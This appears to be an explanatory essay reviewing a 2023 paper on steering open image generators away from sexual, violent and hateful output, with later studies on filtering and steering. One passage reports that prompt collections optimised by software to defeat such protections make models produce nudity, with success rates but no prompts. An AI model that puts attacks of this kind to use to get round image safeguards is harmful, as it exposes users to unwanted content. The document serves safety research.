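# Should image generators learn from the world's ugliness? The 2023 argument of Brack, Friedrich, Schramowski and Kersting

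## The 2023 paper and the question it asks

A text-to-image model is a program that produces a picture from a written description, called the prompt. Anyone with a good home computer could run Stable Diffusion, released in 2022, because its developers published the model's weights (the numbers set during training) for free download. They had trained it on pictures that software collected from the web with little selection. The web contains pornography, gore and racist caricature, and a model trained on such images can produce them, sometimes for users who didn't ask for them.

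People who build such models disagree about whether to keep offensive pictures out of the training data or let the model learn from them and then steer each new image away from such content. In *Mitigating Inappropriateness in Image Generation*, Brack, Friedrich and colleagues (2023) tested steering on eleven open models and favoured it. The paper's subtitle is "Can there be Value in Reflecting the World's Ugliness?"

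### The authors and their earlier work

Manuel Brack is the paper's first author, and his co-authors are Felix Friedrich, Patrick Schramowski and Kristian Kersting. All four worked at the Technical University of Darmstadt in Germany, and all but Friedrich also worked at DFKI, the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence. They put the paper online on 28 May 2023 and presented it as a poster on 28 July at *Challenges in Deployable Generative AI*, a workshop of the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). The organisers' call for papers, *Challenges of Deploying Generative AI* (2023), limited the main text to four pages, so the paper is short, and the argument for their answer takes up about one page.

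The idea behind the paper is older than Stable Diffusion, at least in Schramowski's work. On his university page, he says he studies how large models capture "hidden knowledge", with the aim of addressing ethical concerns. He began with text. His studies, and others by Jentzsch and colleagues, found that language models (programs that learn to predict text) pick up moral norms from their training data, and that these norms line up with people's sense of right and wrong. Schick and colleagues showed that a language model can use what it has learned about toxic text to produce less of it. In *Safe Latent Diffusion* (2023), Schramowski, Brack and colleagues cite this work as the background for trying the same with pictures.

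Schramowski, Tauchmann and Kersting built Q16 (2022), a classifier that sorts images into acceptable and inappropriate ones. The organisation LAION used Q16 to mark suspect images in its image dataset, LAION-5B. Schramowski was affiliated with LAION and co-authored the dataset. Safe Latent Diffusion (SLD) then steered image generation away from a written list of unwanted things and introduced I2P, the collection of user prompts used in the 2023 test. Brack, Friedrich, Schramowski, Kersting and two colleagues developed SEGA (Semantic Guidance), a more general steering method.

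The group contributed to the benchmark, one of the two detectors that scored the images, one of the two steering methods, and the training data behind most of the models it tested. This is fairly common in a young field, but it is a reason to want results from outside Darmstadt as well.

### How a diffusion model makes an image

All eleven models use some form of diffusion. To train a diffusion model, engineers mix random noise into an image and have a neural network estimate the noise. They repeat this with a huge number of images and every amount of noise from slight to total, adjusting the network's weights after each estimate to reduce the error.

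The trained network can then start from pure noise with no picture underneath. It estimates the noise, the program subtracts a small part of that estimate, and the network makes a new estimate from the slightly cleaner result. Most systems of 2023 took around 50 such steps. The early steps settle the overall composition and the later ones fill in fine detail, so a steering correction that starts late can change a wound or a piece of clothing but hardly the layout of the scene. Stable Diffusion runs the whole procedure on a compressed version of the image, the "latent" in the name of SLD, and a decoder then expands the result into pixels.

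A second network, the text encoder, converts the prompt into lists of numbers that represent its meaning. The image network receives these numbers along with the noisy image at every step. Early versions of Stable Diffusion use the text encoder from CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained on 400 million captioned images to give matching pictures and captions similar numbers. The image network has no other access to language, so if the encoder represents a phrase badly, the image network cannot follow it, whether the phrase names something to draw or something to leave out.

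Left to itself, a diffusion model tends to follow the prompt only loosely. The standard remedy is classifier-free guidance. During training, engineers drop the caption from a random share of the examples, so that the same network learns to make predictions both with a prompt and without one. At each step of generation the program asks for both and combines them:

prediction = no-prompt prediction + scale × (prompt prediction − no-prompt prediction)

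The difference in the brackets is the change the prompt makes to the prediction, and the scale multiplies it. Suppose that at one point in the image the network predicts 0.20 without the prompt and 0.25 with it. A scale of 1 gives 0.25, the ordinary prediction for that prompt. A scale of 7 gives 0.20 + 7 × 0.05, or 0.55, a much larger change in the same direction. At a scale of 0 the prompt would have no effect, and typical settings go up to about 20. The steering methods in the 2023 test all build on this formula. They add a second text that describes what the picture should not contain, and use the network's prediction for that text to steer the image away from it.

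That only works if the network has a usable prediction for the unwanted text, and it gets one from its training data.

### What the training data contain

LAION-5B is a list of more than five billion image web addresses, each paired with a caption. Anyone who wants to train on the images downloads them from those addresses. The captions are mostly "alt text", the description that a web page stores for people who cannot see the picture. Website owners often leave it out, write it badly, or write it with search engines in mind.

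Birhane, Prabhu and Kahembwe (2021), in *Multimodal datasets*, examined the predecessor, LAION-400M. Its makers took images and captions from Common Crawl, a non-profit archive of the web, used CLIP to score how well each caption matched its image, and discarded every pair that scored below 0.3. About 414 million pairs remained. The score measures whether the caption fits the image, not whether either is decent, and it doesn't measure fit very well. For a photograph of the astronaut Eileen Collins, CLIP gave 0.28 to a caption that described a portrait of an astronaut and 0.31 to one about a smiling housewife in an orange jumpsuit. Birhane and colleagues made up both captions, so the example shows what could pass the filter but not how often that happened.

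They also found that, of the 34,516 entries whose caption contained "Desi", a word for people of South Asian origin, 34% had a term such as "porn" or "sex" in the caption or web address. For "nun", the share was 16%. These figures may be too high, because the list of terms also included "hot" and "adult", and a check that matches parts of words would find "hot" inside "photo". But counting errors don't explain why searches for ordinary words such as "aunty" brought up pornographic pictures.

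The makers of LAION-5B responded to this criticism by labelling suspect images, but left them in the dataset, partly so that researchers could study them. They advised against using models trained on the data in deployed systems without careful investigation. Stable Diffusion's developers trained it on the English-language part, over 2.32 billion captioned images, and did not exclude those labelled as suspect.

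A network is trained to match its data, and that target doesn't distinguish fair associations from offensive ones. If a word in the captions mostly accompanies images of naked bodies, the model's prediction for that word will lean towards naked bodies. Schramowski and colleagues looked up the 100 images in the dataset closest to the phrase "japanese body" and found that 90% showed explicit nudity, against an average of 22% across 50 countries. They then had Stable Diffusion generate 100 images for each country from the same kind of phrase. More than 75% of the images for Japan showed nudity, against an average of 35%. The two measurements differ too much to show whether the model exaggerates the data, and the researchers deliberately chose an ambiguous phrase to bring out the association, but Japan was well above average in both the dataset and the output.

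### "Inappropriate" and "ugliness"

The authors call the material they want to suppress inappropriate content. They take the definition from *Datasheets for Datasets*, a questionnaire by Timnit Gebru and colleagues for people who publish datasets. The definition covers data that could offend, insult or threaten someone who views it directly, or that "might otherwise cause anxiety". Q16 is named after the question that contains this wording. For the benchmark, the Darmstadt group narrowed the definition to pictures that show hate, harassment, violence, self-harm, sexual content, shocking images or illegal activity.

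The definition depends on how a viewer might react, so it has no fixed boundary. A war photograph meets it, and for some viewers a nude oil painting does too. Schramowski and colleagues accept this, writing that a professional artist and a four-year-old need different settings, and that what counts as inappropriate varies between cultures and keeps changing. In the talk *What if we could just ask AI to be less biased?*, Schramowski (2023) said it is unresolved which values a model should reflect. The seven categories are therefore best understood as a working list that makes measurement possible.

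"Ugliness" in the title refers to the offensive side of what people put on the web, not to bad drawing. The models have absorbed this material with everything else. The paper does not explain the word, but the slides Schramowski, Brack and colleagues made for a 2023 conference talk on SLD suggest where they got it. They use headings such as "Text-to-Image models reflect ugliness", and near the start they quote a line they credit to *Multimodal datasets*, the paper by Birhane and colleagues, which says it is a fantasy to feed AI systems on "the world's beauty, ugliness, and cruelty" and expect only the beauty back.

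The line is not in *Multimodal datasets*. The closest thing there is a question, whether the road to artificial general intelligence (a hypothetical system as versatile as a human being) must involve "feeding models with the online world's ugliness". The line appears in an earlier paper by two of the same people, *Large image datasets* (Prabhu and Birhane, 2020), which prints it word for word without quotation marks and cites *Race After Technology* (2019), a book by the sociologist Ruha Benjamin. The software developer Simon Willison also credited it to her when he posted it on his blog (Willison, 2022). It is therefore very probably Benjamin's, and whoever made the slides mixed up two papers with overlapping authors. Another quotation on the slides, about searches that return pornography for anything linked to womanhood, does come from *Multimodal datasets*.

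The mix-up is harmless, but the line has a different emphasis in its original context. Prabhu and Birhane use it to warn against quick technical fixes for problems rooted in society. In the same section they recommend deleting the pornographic and voyeuristic pictures they had found in ImageNet, an older dataset of 14 million images, mainly because the people in them had never consented. They accept that a model reflects its data but don't see this as a reason to keep every image. Brack and colleagues start from the same fact and ask whether the reflection might be useful.

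### Where developers can intervene

Developers can filter the training data, removing unwanted images before the model learns from them. They can train a finished model further so that it no longer produces a chosen concept, which researchers call concept erasure. They can leave the weights unchanged and give the model text naming what to avoid each time it makes an image, which is inference-time instruction. A company that runs a model as an online service can also refuse prompts with banned words and scan finished images before users see them.

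Brack and colleagues answer yes to the question in their title. They argue that once a model has learned what offensive images look like, it can avoid them when instructed, and that this works better than relying on filtered training data alone. They still want developers to curate the data carefully so that it covers many kinds of offensive material across different cultures and contexts.

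## The test of eleven models: methods, results and limits

Brack and colleagues compared negative prompting and SEGA, two ways of giving a model such an instruction. The methods differ in where the prediction for the unwanted text enters the formula for classifier-free guidance.

### How the methods steer an image

Negative prompting uses the network's prediction for the unwanted text in place of its no-prompt prediction:

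prediction = unwanted-text prediction + scale × (prompt prediction − unwanted-text prediction)

Each step therefore moves the image both towards the prompt and away from the unwanted text. The network still makes two predictions per step, so the method takes no extra time, and ready-made code was available for every model in the test. But a single scale controls both movements, so users cannot push harder against the unwanted text without also making the image follow the prompt more strictly.

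SEGA keeps the ordinary formula and subtracts a separate correction:

prediction = ordinary guided prediction − SEGA scale × (unwanted-text prediction − no-prompt prediction)

The program applies this correction to only a small share of the thousands of numbers that make up a prediction. It ranks the numbers by how much the unwanted text changes them, in either direction, and a threshold of 0.95 means it corrects only the top 5%. The method's paper, *SEGA* (2023), recommends 0.95 or more for most edits, and 0.8 to 0.9 for changes to the whole picture, such as a new painting style.

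Suppose a prediction has two components, A and B, and the guidance scale is 7.5. The prompt affects both equally, but the unwanted text changes A a lot and B hardly at all.

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| No-prompt prediction | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Prompt prediction | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Unwanted-text prediction | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Result with plain guidance | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| Result with negative prompting | 1.25 | 2.875 |
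| Result with SEGA | 1.7 | 3.2 |

Plain guidance gives 0.2 + 7.5 × 0.4, or 3.2, for both A and B. Negative prompting gives 0.5 + 7.5 × 0.1, or 1.25, for A and 0.25 + 7.5 × 0.35, or 2.875, for B, so B changes too, although it has little to do with the unwanted text. SEGA, with a scale of 5 and a threshold that selects only A, lowers A by 5 × 0.3, to 1.7, and leaves B at 3.2. Small changes like the one to B add up over a whole picture, so negative prompting often produces a visibly different image.

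SEGA has two further settings. The warm-up is the number of steps that pass before the correction starts. A warm-up of 15 steps or more confines the changes mostly to details, and a larger change to the composition needs an earlier start. Momentum adds a share of a running average of past corrections, which the program updates at each step:

new average = β × old average + (1 − β) × latest correction

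Here β is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how slowly the average changes. Components that need the same correction step after step get a stronger one. The average also builds up during the warm-up, so the correction can start late and still be strong. According to *SEGA*, most edits work without momentum.

SLD, the group's earlier method, places its correction inside the brackets of the guidance formula:

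prediction = no-prompt prediction + scale × (prompt prediction − no-prompt prediction − weight × (unwanted-text prediction − no-prompt prediction))

The weight is zero wherever the prompt prediction exceeds the unwanted-text prediction by at least a set threshold. Elsewhere it grows with the gap between the two, up to a limit of 1. (The printed formula has 1 as the lowest weight, but the accompanying explanation only makes sense if 1 is the highest.) Schramowski and colleagues offered four settings, from weak to maximum. The weak setting usually removed superficial blood splatters but not severe injuries. With nudity, the medium setting tended to add something like a bikini, and the strong and maximum settings tended to add something closer to a dress.

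At the maximum setting, the threshold is so high that SLD corrects almost every component. If we ignore momentum, the example above would give 0.95 for A and 2.825 for B, close to the results of negative prompting. Schramowski and colleagues also saw that the images resembled those produced with negative prompting.

They had designed SLD for models that work on compressed images. SEGA also works on models that generate pixels directly, and the 2023 test used it instead, with settings chosen to alter images about as much as SLD's strong setting does.

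### The prompts and the models

The prompts came from I2P, which Schramowski and colleagues had collected from Lexica, a searchable archive of images that Stable Diffusion users had made on the project's official Discord server. They searched the archive for 26 words and phrases, such as "bullying", "eating disorder" and "vandalism", and took the prompts behind the top 250 images for each. Removing duplicates left 4,703 prompts.

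Lexica ranks images by how well the picture matches the search term, so a prompt entered the collection because of the image it had produced, not its wording. An automatic toxicity checker rated only 1.5% of the prompts as toxic, so a filter that looks for bad words would miss most of them. One example from Brack and colleagues contains the word "happy", yet models generated disturbing faces from it. But because I2P consists of prompts already linked to troubling images, its failure rates are much higher than an ordinary user would see.

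The eleven models fall into four groups:

- **Official versions of Stable Diffusion:** 1.4, 1.5, 2.0 and 2.1.
- **Versions that users had trained further:** Dreamlike Photoreal, for realistic photographs; Epic Diffusion, a blend of several such versions; and Cutesexyrobutts, for sexualised pictures.
- **Stable Diffusion with a different text encoder:** AltDiffusion, which accepts prompts in nine languages, and MultiFusion, whose encoder builds on a large language model and accepts images as well as text.
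- **Other designs:** Paella, which works on an image compressed into a fixed set of codes, and DeepFloyd IF, which works directly on pixels.

Brack and colleagues ran each of the eleven models on 4,703 prompts without steering, with SEGA and with negative prompting. They made ten images per prompt under each condition, about 1.55 million in total. For every model, both steering methods used the same list of twenty items to avoid, taken from SLD and ranging from hate and harassment to brutality and cruelty.

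Fourteen of those twenty items had also been search terms for I2P, word for word. The test therefore measures how well steering works when the developer has named the problem in advance. It provides little evidence about offensive content that nobody thought to list.

### Scoring the images

The 1.55 million images were too many to check by hand, so two programs classified them. Q16 was trained on a database of pictures that people in the United States had rated from 1 (immoral) to 5 (praiseworthy), and it flags images that resemble those with an average rating below 2.5. The database contains almost no explicit nudity, so the researchers added NudeNet, a nudity detector, and counted only exposed genitals as a violation. An image counted as inappropriate if either program flagged it.

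The main result is the share of flagged images. The researchers also report the "expected maximum inappropriateness", which estimates this share for the worst of 25 prompts. For each prompt, they calculate the share of its ten images that the programs flagged. They draw 25 prompts at random, note the highest share among them, repeat the draw many times and average the results. A value of 97% means that someone who tries 25 of these prompts can expect almost all the images from at least one of them to be flagged.

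### Results

The table gives the share of flagged images over all seven categories of I2P.

| Model | No steering | SEGA | Negative prompting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 38% | 12% | 16% |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 38% | 11% | 16% |
| Stable Diffusion 2.0 | 36% | 11% | 14% |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 35% | 9% | 13% |
| Dreamlike Photoreal | 33% | 10% | 14% |
| Epic Diffusion | 36% | 11% | 14% |
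| Cutesexyrobutts | 51% | 17% | 29% |
| AltDiffusion | 34% | 12% | 12% |
| MultiFusion | 31% | 4% | 6% |
| Paella | 55% | 27% | 40% |
| DeepFloyd IF | 38% | 15% | 19% |

Averaged over the eleven models, the share of inappropriate images fell from 39% to 13% with SEGA and to 18% with negative prompting. SEGA did better on every model except AltDiffusion, where the two methods tied. Newer models have since replaced all eleven, so the scores are dated, but the reduction was large and appeared in every model design.

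The reduction varied by type of content. In *SEGA*'s breakdown for Stable Diffusion 1.5, the share of images flagged fell from 29% to 4% for sexual prompts and from 40% to 7% for self-harm, but only from 51% to 19% for prompts in the "shocking" category.

Cutesexyrobutts had a high starting rate because its makers had trained it to produce sexualised images. Steering with SEGA still cut that rate by two thirds. Paella also had a high rate, although it was trained on LAION-5B like most of the other models. Brack and colleagues call its rate surprising but don't offer a cause. Paella also responded least to steering.

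With SEGA, MultiFusion produced a third as many flagged images as Stable Diffusion 1.4, although both use the same image network. The researchers credit MultiFusion's text encoder, which they say represents the meaning of a phrase better and so specifies more clearly what the image network should avoid. This explanation is plausible, but it rests on one model. AltDiffusion also has a replacement encoder and did no better than Stable Diffusion 1.4 with SEGA, though its encoder is another version of CLIP, not a large language model like MultiFusion's. Brack, Friedrich, Schramowski and Kersting had all worked on MultiFusion as well.

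The worst-case figures improved much less than the averages. For Stable Diffusion 1.4, the expected maximum fell from 97% to 69% with SEGA and 80% with negative prompting. For Paella it was still 89% with SEGA. Certain prompts kept producing flagged images despite the instruction, and the average understates the risk for a user who enters one of them.

### Limits of the measurement

Q16 flags some harmless pictures. Schramowski and colleagues put its false-positive rate at about 9%, the share of images that it and NudeNet still flagged under SLD's maximum setting. They assumed that most of those images were acceptable but did not report a manual count. If the figure is right, many of the SEGA results in the table are close to the lowest score the test can give, and a difference of two or three points between them means little.

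The false-alarm rate can't be the same for every model, though. Only 4% of the images from MultiFusion with SEGA were flagged, so false alarms can't have exceeded 4% for that model. Perhaps Q16 wrongly flags its style of picture less often, and part of its lead over the other models would then be unrelated to safety.

False alarms also raise the worst-case figures, because the expected maximum depends on the highest of 25 results. But random errors explain only part of these figures. If Q16 wrongly flagged 9% of images at random and there were no real violations, the expected maximum for 25 prompts would be about 30%, far below the 69% for Stable Diffusion 1.4 with SEGA. The flags must therefore cluster on particular prompts. Some clusters may still be false alarms, for example where a prompt specifies a dark style that Q16 misclassifies as violence.

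Q16 and NudeNet may not work on generated images, and Brack and colleagues admit that nobody had developed them for this purpose. In *SEGA*, the researchers tried to label generated faces with a classifier that was over 95% accurate on photographs of celebrities, but its accuracy fell below 20% for some features, so they switched to human raters. The 2023 test of eleven models had no such human check.

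Human ratings also showed that steering often weakens something without removing it. In *SEGA*, steering away from facial features such as beards or glasses removed the feature in 92% of cases. Attempts to remove particular objects from a scene succeeded in only 30%, often because some of the objects remained. Partial removal may be good enough for a crowd or a row of trees, but it can still leave a picture gory.

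Brack and colleagues did not measure image quality in the 2023 paper. The nearest evidence comes from earlier tests of SLD, in which Schramowski and colleagues used the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID). FID compares the statistics of generated images with those of real photographs, and lower scores are better. The score rose from 14.4 for plain Stable Diffusion to 18.3 with SLD's strong setting, a moderate loss of quality. The match between images and captions hardly changed.

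They also showed people pairs of images, one made with SLD and one without. With the strong setting, 63% of answers rated the SLD image at least as good in quality, and 60% rated it at least as good a match for the caption. The researchers concluded that people slightly preferred SLD, but these percentages don't show that because they include answers that expressed no preference. If about a quarter of the answers were ties and the rest split evenly, the result for quality would also be 63%. The study does suggest that SLD did no obvious damage to ordinary pictures.

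The researchers tuned SEGA for the task but ran negative prompting with its default settings, which may account for some of SEGA's lead. They tested only these two methods, although their introduction criticises concept erasure and filters that scan finished images, so the table does not show that steering works better than those alternatives. They also did not try prompts written deliberately to defeat the steering.

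### How these methods stand in 2026

Researchers have since tested steering against such deliberate attacks, with mixed results for the older methods. Choi, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Removal Guidance*, used several collections of prompts that software had optimised to make protected models produce nudity. On one collection, P4D, plain Stable Diffusion 1.4 produced nudity for 85% of the prompts, compared with 91% with SLD's strong setting and 34% with negative prompting. SLD's strong setting had done better than negative prompting on I2P, so success with ordinary users' prompts is a poor guide to success against an attacker.

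Their own method, Concept Removal Guidance, varies the strength of the correction. At each step it estimates how strongly the unwanted concept is present by checking how closely the prediction for the prompt lines up with the direction of the unwanted text. It corrects only when the estimate exceeds a set level, and in proportion to the excess. The method reduced the figure for Stable Diffusion 1.4 to 3%.

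Concept Removal Guidance also helped on newer models. For Stable Diffusion 3, the share on P4D was 68% without protection, 14% with negative prompting and 6% with Concept Removal Guidance. For SDXL, the figures were 75%, 21% and 6%. The method slows generation because the network has to make a third prediction at each step. An image from Stable Diffusion 3 took 7.5 seconds instead of 5.5.

Choi and colleagues chose their list of unwanted terms partly by checking candidates against images from P4D, which gave the method some advantage. When they instead used eight words that a chatbot suggested, the result for Stable Diffusion 1.4 rose from 3% to 5% on P4D, so the advantage there was small. On another collection, MMA-Diffusion, the result rose from 16% to 27%.

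These tests concern nudity, but *Decoupled Safety Control* (2026) covers seven categories much like those of I2P, using a different set of prompts. Its method can be added to SLD. At each step, it suppresses the unwanted content fully, limits the suppression where it would damage the rest of the picture, or adds nothing. On Stable Diffusion 1.4, the average share of inappropriate images was 22% without protection, 17% with SLD and 13% with both. The improvement over SLD is much smaller than the gains against nudity attacks.

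Researchers have also applied steering to models that do not use diffusion. Autoregressive image models build a picture from a sequence of small pieces, much as a language model builds a sentence, and they can also use a form of classifier-free guidance. Shakibania, Grebe and colleagues (2026) tested negative prompting and an adapted version of SLD on three of these models in *OBLIVIATE*, using NudeNet to count explicit images from I2P prompts. On Liquid, the share of explicit images fell from 18% to 8% with negative prompting and 7% with SLD. On Emu3-Gen, it fell from 8% to 3% with either method.

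On Janus-Pro, negative prompting lowered the share only from 14% to 11%, and SLD raised it to 20%. Shakibania and colleagues had to rework SLD for a kind of model it was not designed for, so their adaptation may be at fault. But the same version worked on the other two models, and a developer who had tested it only on those would not have known that it could raise the share on another model.

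## The case for keeping the material in training and suppressing it at inference

Brack and colleagues argue that developers who remove offensive images from the training data also remove the knowledge a model needs to avoid making similar ones. The steering formulas make this plausible. In the worked example for SEGA, the unwanted text raised the prediction for component A from 0.2 to 0.5, giving a correction of 1.5. A model that had learned almost nothing about the unwanted text might predict 0.21 instead of 0.5, and the correction would shrink to 0.05.

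In their paper on SLD, Schramowski and colleagues concluded, "we do not advise removing potentially inappropriate content entirely from the training data". They assumed that complete removal would make such content harder to target later, but they didn't test this. They also suggested measuring the effect of more balanced datasets.

### Filtering and the other alternatives

Image models can produce unsafe pictures even when unsafe images have been filtered out of their training data. Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026), in *No Safe Dose*, trained a model on 7.85 million images after removing every image that a safety classifier considered unsafe. They then gave it 10,000 prompts, nine tenths of which invited unsafe content, and the same classifier judged 16.6% of the results unsafe. They suggest that the model can combine harmless elements into a harmful picture. If so, developers need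 some control over the output even after strict filtering, and that control may work better in a model trained on the kind of material it is meant to avoid.

Brack and colleagues also favor suppression at inference because standards vary. Filtering the training data builds one definition of "inappropriate" into the model, and a developer who wants another has to filter the data again and retrain from scratch. Editing a written instruction takes a minute. A service for medical illustrators could delete "blood" and "bodily fluids" from the list of twenty items and keep "hate" and "harassment", while a service for children could use the full list with the same model. Users can also read the list if the developer publishes it, which Schramowski and colleagues urge developers to do because the same technique could be used for censorship.

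This is probably the best part of the case, and it holds even if exposure to offensive images turns out not to matter. But if a hand gesture became a hate sign after the training data were collected, the model would not have learned its new name. The developer would have to describe what the gesture looks like, and the model might not be able to follow the description.

Concept erasure takes less computation than retraining, but Brack and colleagues object that it, too, fixes one definition of inappropriate content in the model's weights. Filters for banned words would miss most of the prompts in I2P. Filters that scan finished images waste the computation spent on every image they discard and frustrate users, who wait for a picture and get nothing.

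The complaint about waste is fair, but a discarded image harms no one. Schramowski and colleagues themselves recommend adding Stable Diffusion's image checker to SLD in sensitive applications, such as those for children. They also found that Lexica's own image generator produced pictures the checker would have withheld, apparently because the site didn't use it, but an operator can leave out a steering instruction just as easily.

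Brack and colleagues also warn that filtering can damage a model's other abilities. They cite work by Nichol and colleagues on GLIDE, an earlier image model from OpenAI, but don't describe the damage. In *No Safe Dose*, filtering had no measurable effect on general quality. The FID score was 28.1 for the filtered model and 27.9 for one trained on the same collection with its 1.2% of unsafe images left in. This suggests that filtering doesn't harm ordinary pictures, but FID doesn't measure whether a model has become worse at following an instruction to avoid something.

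### What the Stable Diffusion versions show

Brack and colleagues compare versions of Stable Diffusion as evidence that steering beats filtering. Its developers rigorously removed explicit pornographic material from the training data for version 2.0, then continued training that model with a much looser filter to make 2.1. The table gives the share of images generated from I2P's sexual prompts that were flagged. Bracketed figures give each steered result as a percentage of the same model's unsteered rate.

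| Model | Filter | No steering | SEGA | Negative prompting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | None | 29% | 5% (17%) | 9% (31%) |
| Stable Diffusion 2.0 | Strict | 23% | 4% (17%) | 6% (26%) |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | Loose | 22% | 3% (14%) | 5% (23%) |

The strict filter came with a drop from 29% to 23%, while SEGA lowered the unfiltered model's figure to 5%. On this benchmark, an instruction did much more than a filter alone, as Brack and colleagues claim.

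They also claim that exposure during training makes a model better at avoiding the material, but the table doesn't support that. If it were true, SEGA should have worked less well on version 2.0, whose developers had removed most of the pornography. Instead, SEGA reduced the rate to about 17% of the unsteered level in both models. Negative prompting worked slightly better on the filtered model than on the unfiltered one.

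Version 2.1 fits their case better but is weak evidence for it. It was trained on more sexual material than 2.0, and SEGA left a smaller share of unwanted images, but the gap was one percentage point between rounded figures and 2.1 had also trained for longer. The rate without SEGA also fell slightly, although extra sexual images should have raised it if they had any effect, so something other than the filter probably affected the results.

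The 2.x versions also replace the text encoder, OpenAI's CLIP, with an open-source replication. Schramowski and colleagues point out that the filter for 2.0 did not apply to the encoder's training data. The filtered model therefore combined an image network trained on little pornography with an encoder that may have been trained on a lot of it.

Their results for hateful content suggest how much such differences can matter. At SLD's maximum setting, the share of flagged images for hate prompts fell from 40% to 9% on version 1.4, but only from 44% to 15% on version 2.0. The filter targeted sexual content, so it is unlikely to explain why SLD reduced hateful content less on version 2.0. The new encoder is a more likely cause, and it could just as easily have hidden or exaggerated any effect of filtering on the results for sexual prompts.

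Schramowski and colleagues also tested filtering and steering together. For sexual prompts, SLD at its maximum setting left 6% of images flagged on the unfiltered model and 5% on the filtered one. The combination also did better on the test that paired country names with the word "body". Filtering alone cut the average share of nude images by two thirds, to 12%, while SLD on the unfiltered model cut it to 9% and both together cut it to 6%. Across all seven I2P categories the combination had no advantage, with 10% against 9% for SLD on the unfiltered model, but a filter for sexual images would not be expected to reduce other content such as vandalism.

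The filter did far better on the "body" test than on I2P, perhaps because the "body" test counted only nudity, while the I2P score covers anything that Q16 flags, including disturbing pictures without nudity. The drop from 29% to 23% may therefore understate how much nudity the filter prevented.

### MultiFusion and the wording of the instruction

Brack and colleagues also cite MultiFusion as evidence. When SEGA was used, the classifiers flagged 1% of the images MultiFusion generated from sexual prompts, compared with 5% for Stable Diffusion 1.4. The researchers attribute MultiFusion's low scores to its text encoder, and conclude that a model must understand an instruction well to follow it.

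Bellagente, Brack and colleagues (2023) built the encoder in *MultiFusion* by further training a language model with 13 billion parameters on pairs of sentences. The training moved the representations of two sentences closer together when one followed from the other and further apart when they contradicted each other. An encoder trained this way could plausibly separate what the user wants from what the instruction forbids more cleanly than CLIP does.

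But to connect the encoder, Bellagente and colleagues retrained the layers through which text influences the image, about 15% of the image network's parameters, on some 40 million captioned images. That retraining could account for part of the difference from Stable Diffusion 1.4.

The encoder also isn't better at everything. In a test with prompts such as "a green bench and a red car", people found both objects in the right colours in 22% of MultiFusion's images and 30% of Stable Diffusion's. MultiFusion did better, at 58%, only when the prompt included a picture of each object. In Bellagente and colleagues' example of negative prompting, a picture of the unwanted thing also worked better than a written description. This fits the idea that a fuller description makes steering more effective, but the 2023 test used text alone. Other researchers could not easily check the result, because Bellagente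 and colleagues decided not to release the weights.

Even if the encoder does explain MultiFusion's advantage, this result doesn't support keeping offensive images in the training data. Most of MultiFusion's image network comes from version 1.4, so the advantage can't come from training on many more such images. A developer might get much of the same benefit by pairing a filtered image dataset with an encoder trained on a wide range of text about violence and abuse.

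### A test with toxic text

To test whether exposure helps, researchers need to train the same model on different amounts of offensive material and then steer each version the same way. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) did this in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, using language models of about one billion parameters. They trained each model on the same amount of C4, a cleaned collection of web text, and added posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abusive language. The share of 4chan data ranged from 0% to 25% in steps of five percentage points.

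Their hypothesis concerns the way networks store concepts. A network often represents a concept as a direction in the space of its internal activations (the numbers it computes as it processes a text). When it has more concepts than dimensions, some directions must overlap, and a push away from one concept shifts others too. Li and colleagues define a concept's entanglement as its largest overlap with any other concept:

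entanglement of concept i = largest value of |vᵢ · vⱼ| over all other concepts j

The directions vᵢ and vⱼ have length 1, so the result lies between 0, for no overlap, and 1, for complete overlap. At an entanglement of 0.8, moving the activations one unit away from toxicity also moves them 0.8 units along the direction of another concept, which may be harmless. In a toy network with four dimensions and twelve features, the entanglement of rare features fell as the researchers added more examples of them. They expected more toxic text to reduce the entanglement of toxicity in the same way. Simple classifiers applied to the language models' activations recognised toxic text slightly better after the models were trained with 25% 4chan data.

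Li and colleagues steered the models by finding directions linked to toxicity in 30 attention heads (components that pass information between words) and shifting the activations away from them as the models wrote. They also tried a written instruction to be respectful and avoid toxic content. The table compares the clean model with the one trained on 10% 4chan data. Toxicity is an automatic rating, from 0 to 100, of the model's responses to prompts from Toxigen, a collection of texts about demographic groups. Loss measures how poorly the model predicts ordinary web text, so a higher loss means less fluent writing.

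| | Toxicity, clean | Toxicity, 10% 4chan | Loss, clean | Loss, 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 41.4 | 49.5 | 2.60 | 2.62 |
| Written instruction | 32.1 | 29.1 | 2.62 | 2.62 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 | 2.63 | 2.65 |
| Medium steering | 28.3 | 8.2 | 2.72 | 2.85 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 | 2.88 | 3.23 |

Without steering, the model trained on 4chan data was more toxic than the clean model. Under weak steering it was less than half as toxic as the clean model, and its fluency barely fell. Strong steering nearly eliminated toxicity but made the writing clearly worse. The 4chan model's advantage doesn't depend on worse writing, because at similar losses (2.85 and 2.88) its toxicity score was 8.2 and the clean model's was 19.8.

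With a written instruction, the closest equivalent to steering an image model with text, the exposed model's advantage on Toxigen was only three points. The advantage was larger on a second collection, Real Toxicity Prompts, where the exposed model scored 24.8 and the clean one 31.0. Exposure also helped when the researchers detoxified the models by training them on pairs of better and worse answers. That method gave a Toxigen score of 27.5 with 10% 4chan data and 38.9 without. Ordinary fine-tuning on good examples produced almost no difference.

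Above 10% 4chan data, the toxicity of the steered models rose again, though it stayed below that of the clean model. Li and colleagues advise developers to find the right amount by experiment.

This is good evidence that exposure can make unwanted content easier to suppress, at least in small language models. It is less clear how far this applies to images. Li and colleagues changed the training data for the whole model, whereas a developer who filters images usually leaves the text encoder as it was. The encoder may still represent "cruelty" well, even if the image network was trained on few examples of it. 4chan also has a distinctive style, which may be easier to detect and suppress than violence or humiliation scattered through billions of web pictures.

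Researchers who work on language models still disagree about filtering. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) cites further work in which toxic training text led to safer models, but accepts that developers may need to filter out especially harmful examples of AI behaviour. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) calls filtering the safer option because developers do not yet have robust safeguards to add after training. But it deals mainly with dangerous capabilities, where a developer may want the model to be ignorant because it can't help someone make a weapon without knowing how. A model can produce an insulting picture even if it was never trained on one.

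### Steering after concept erasure

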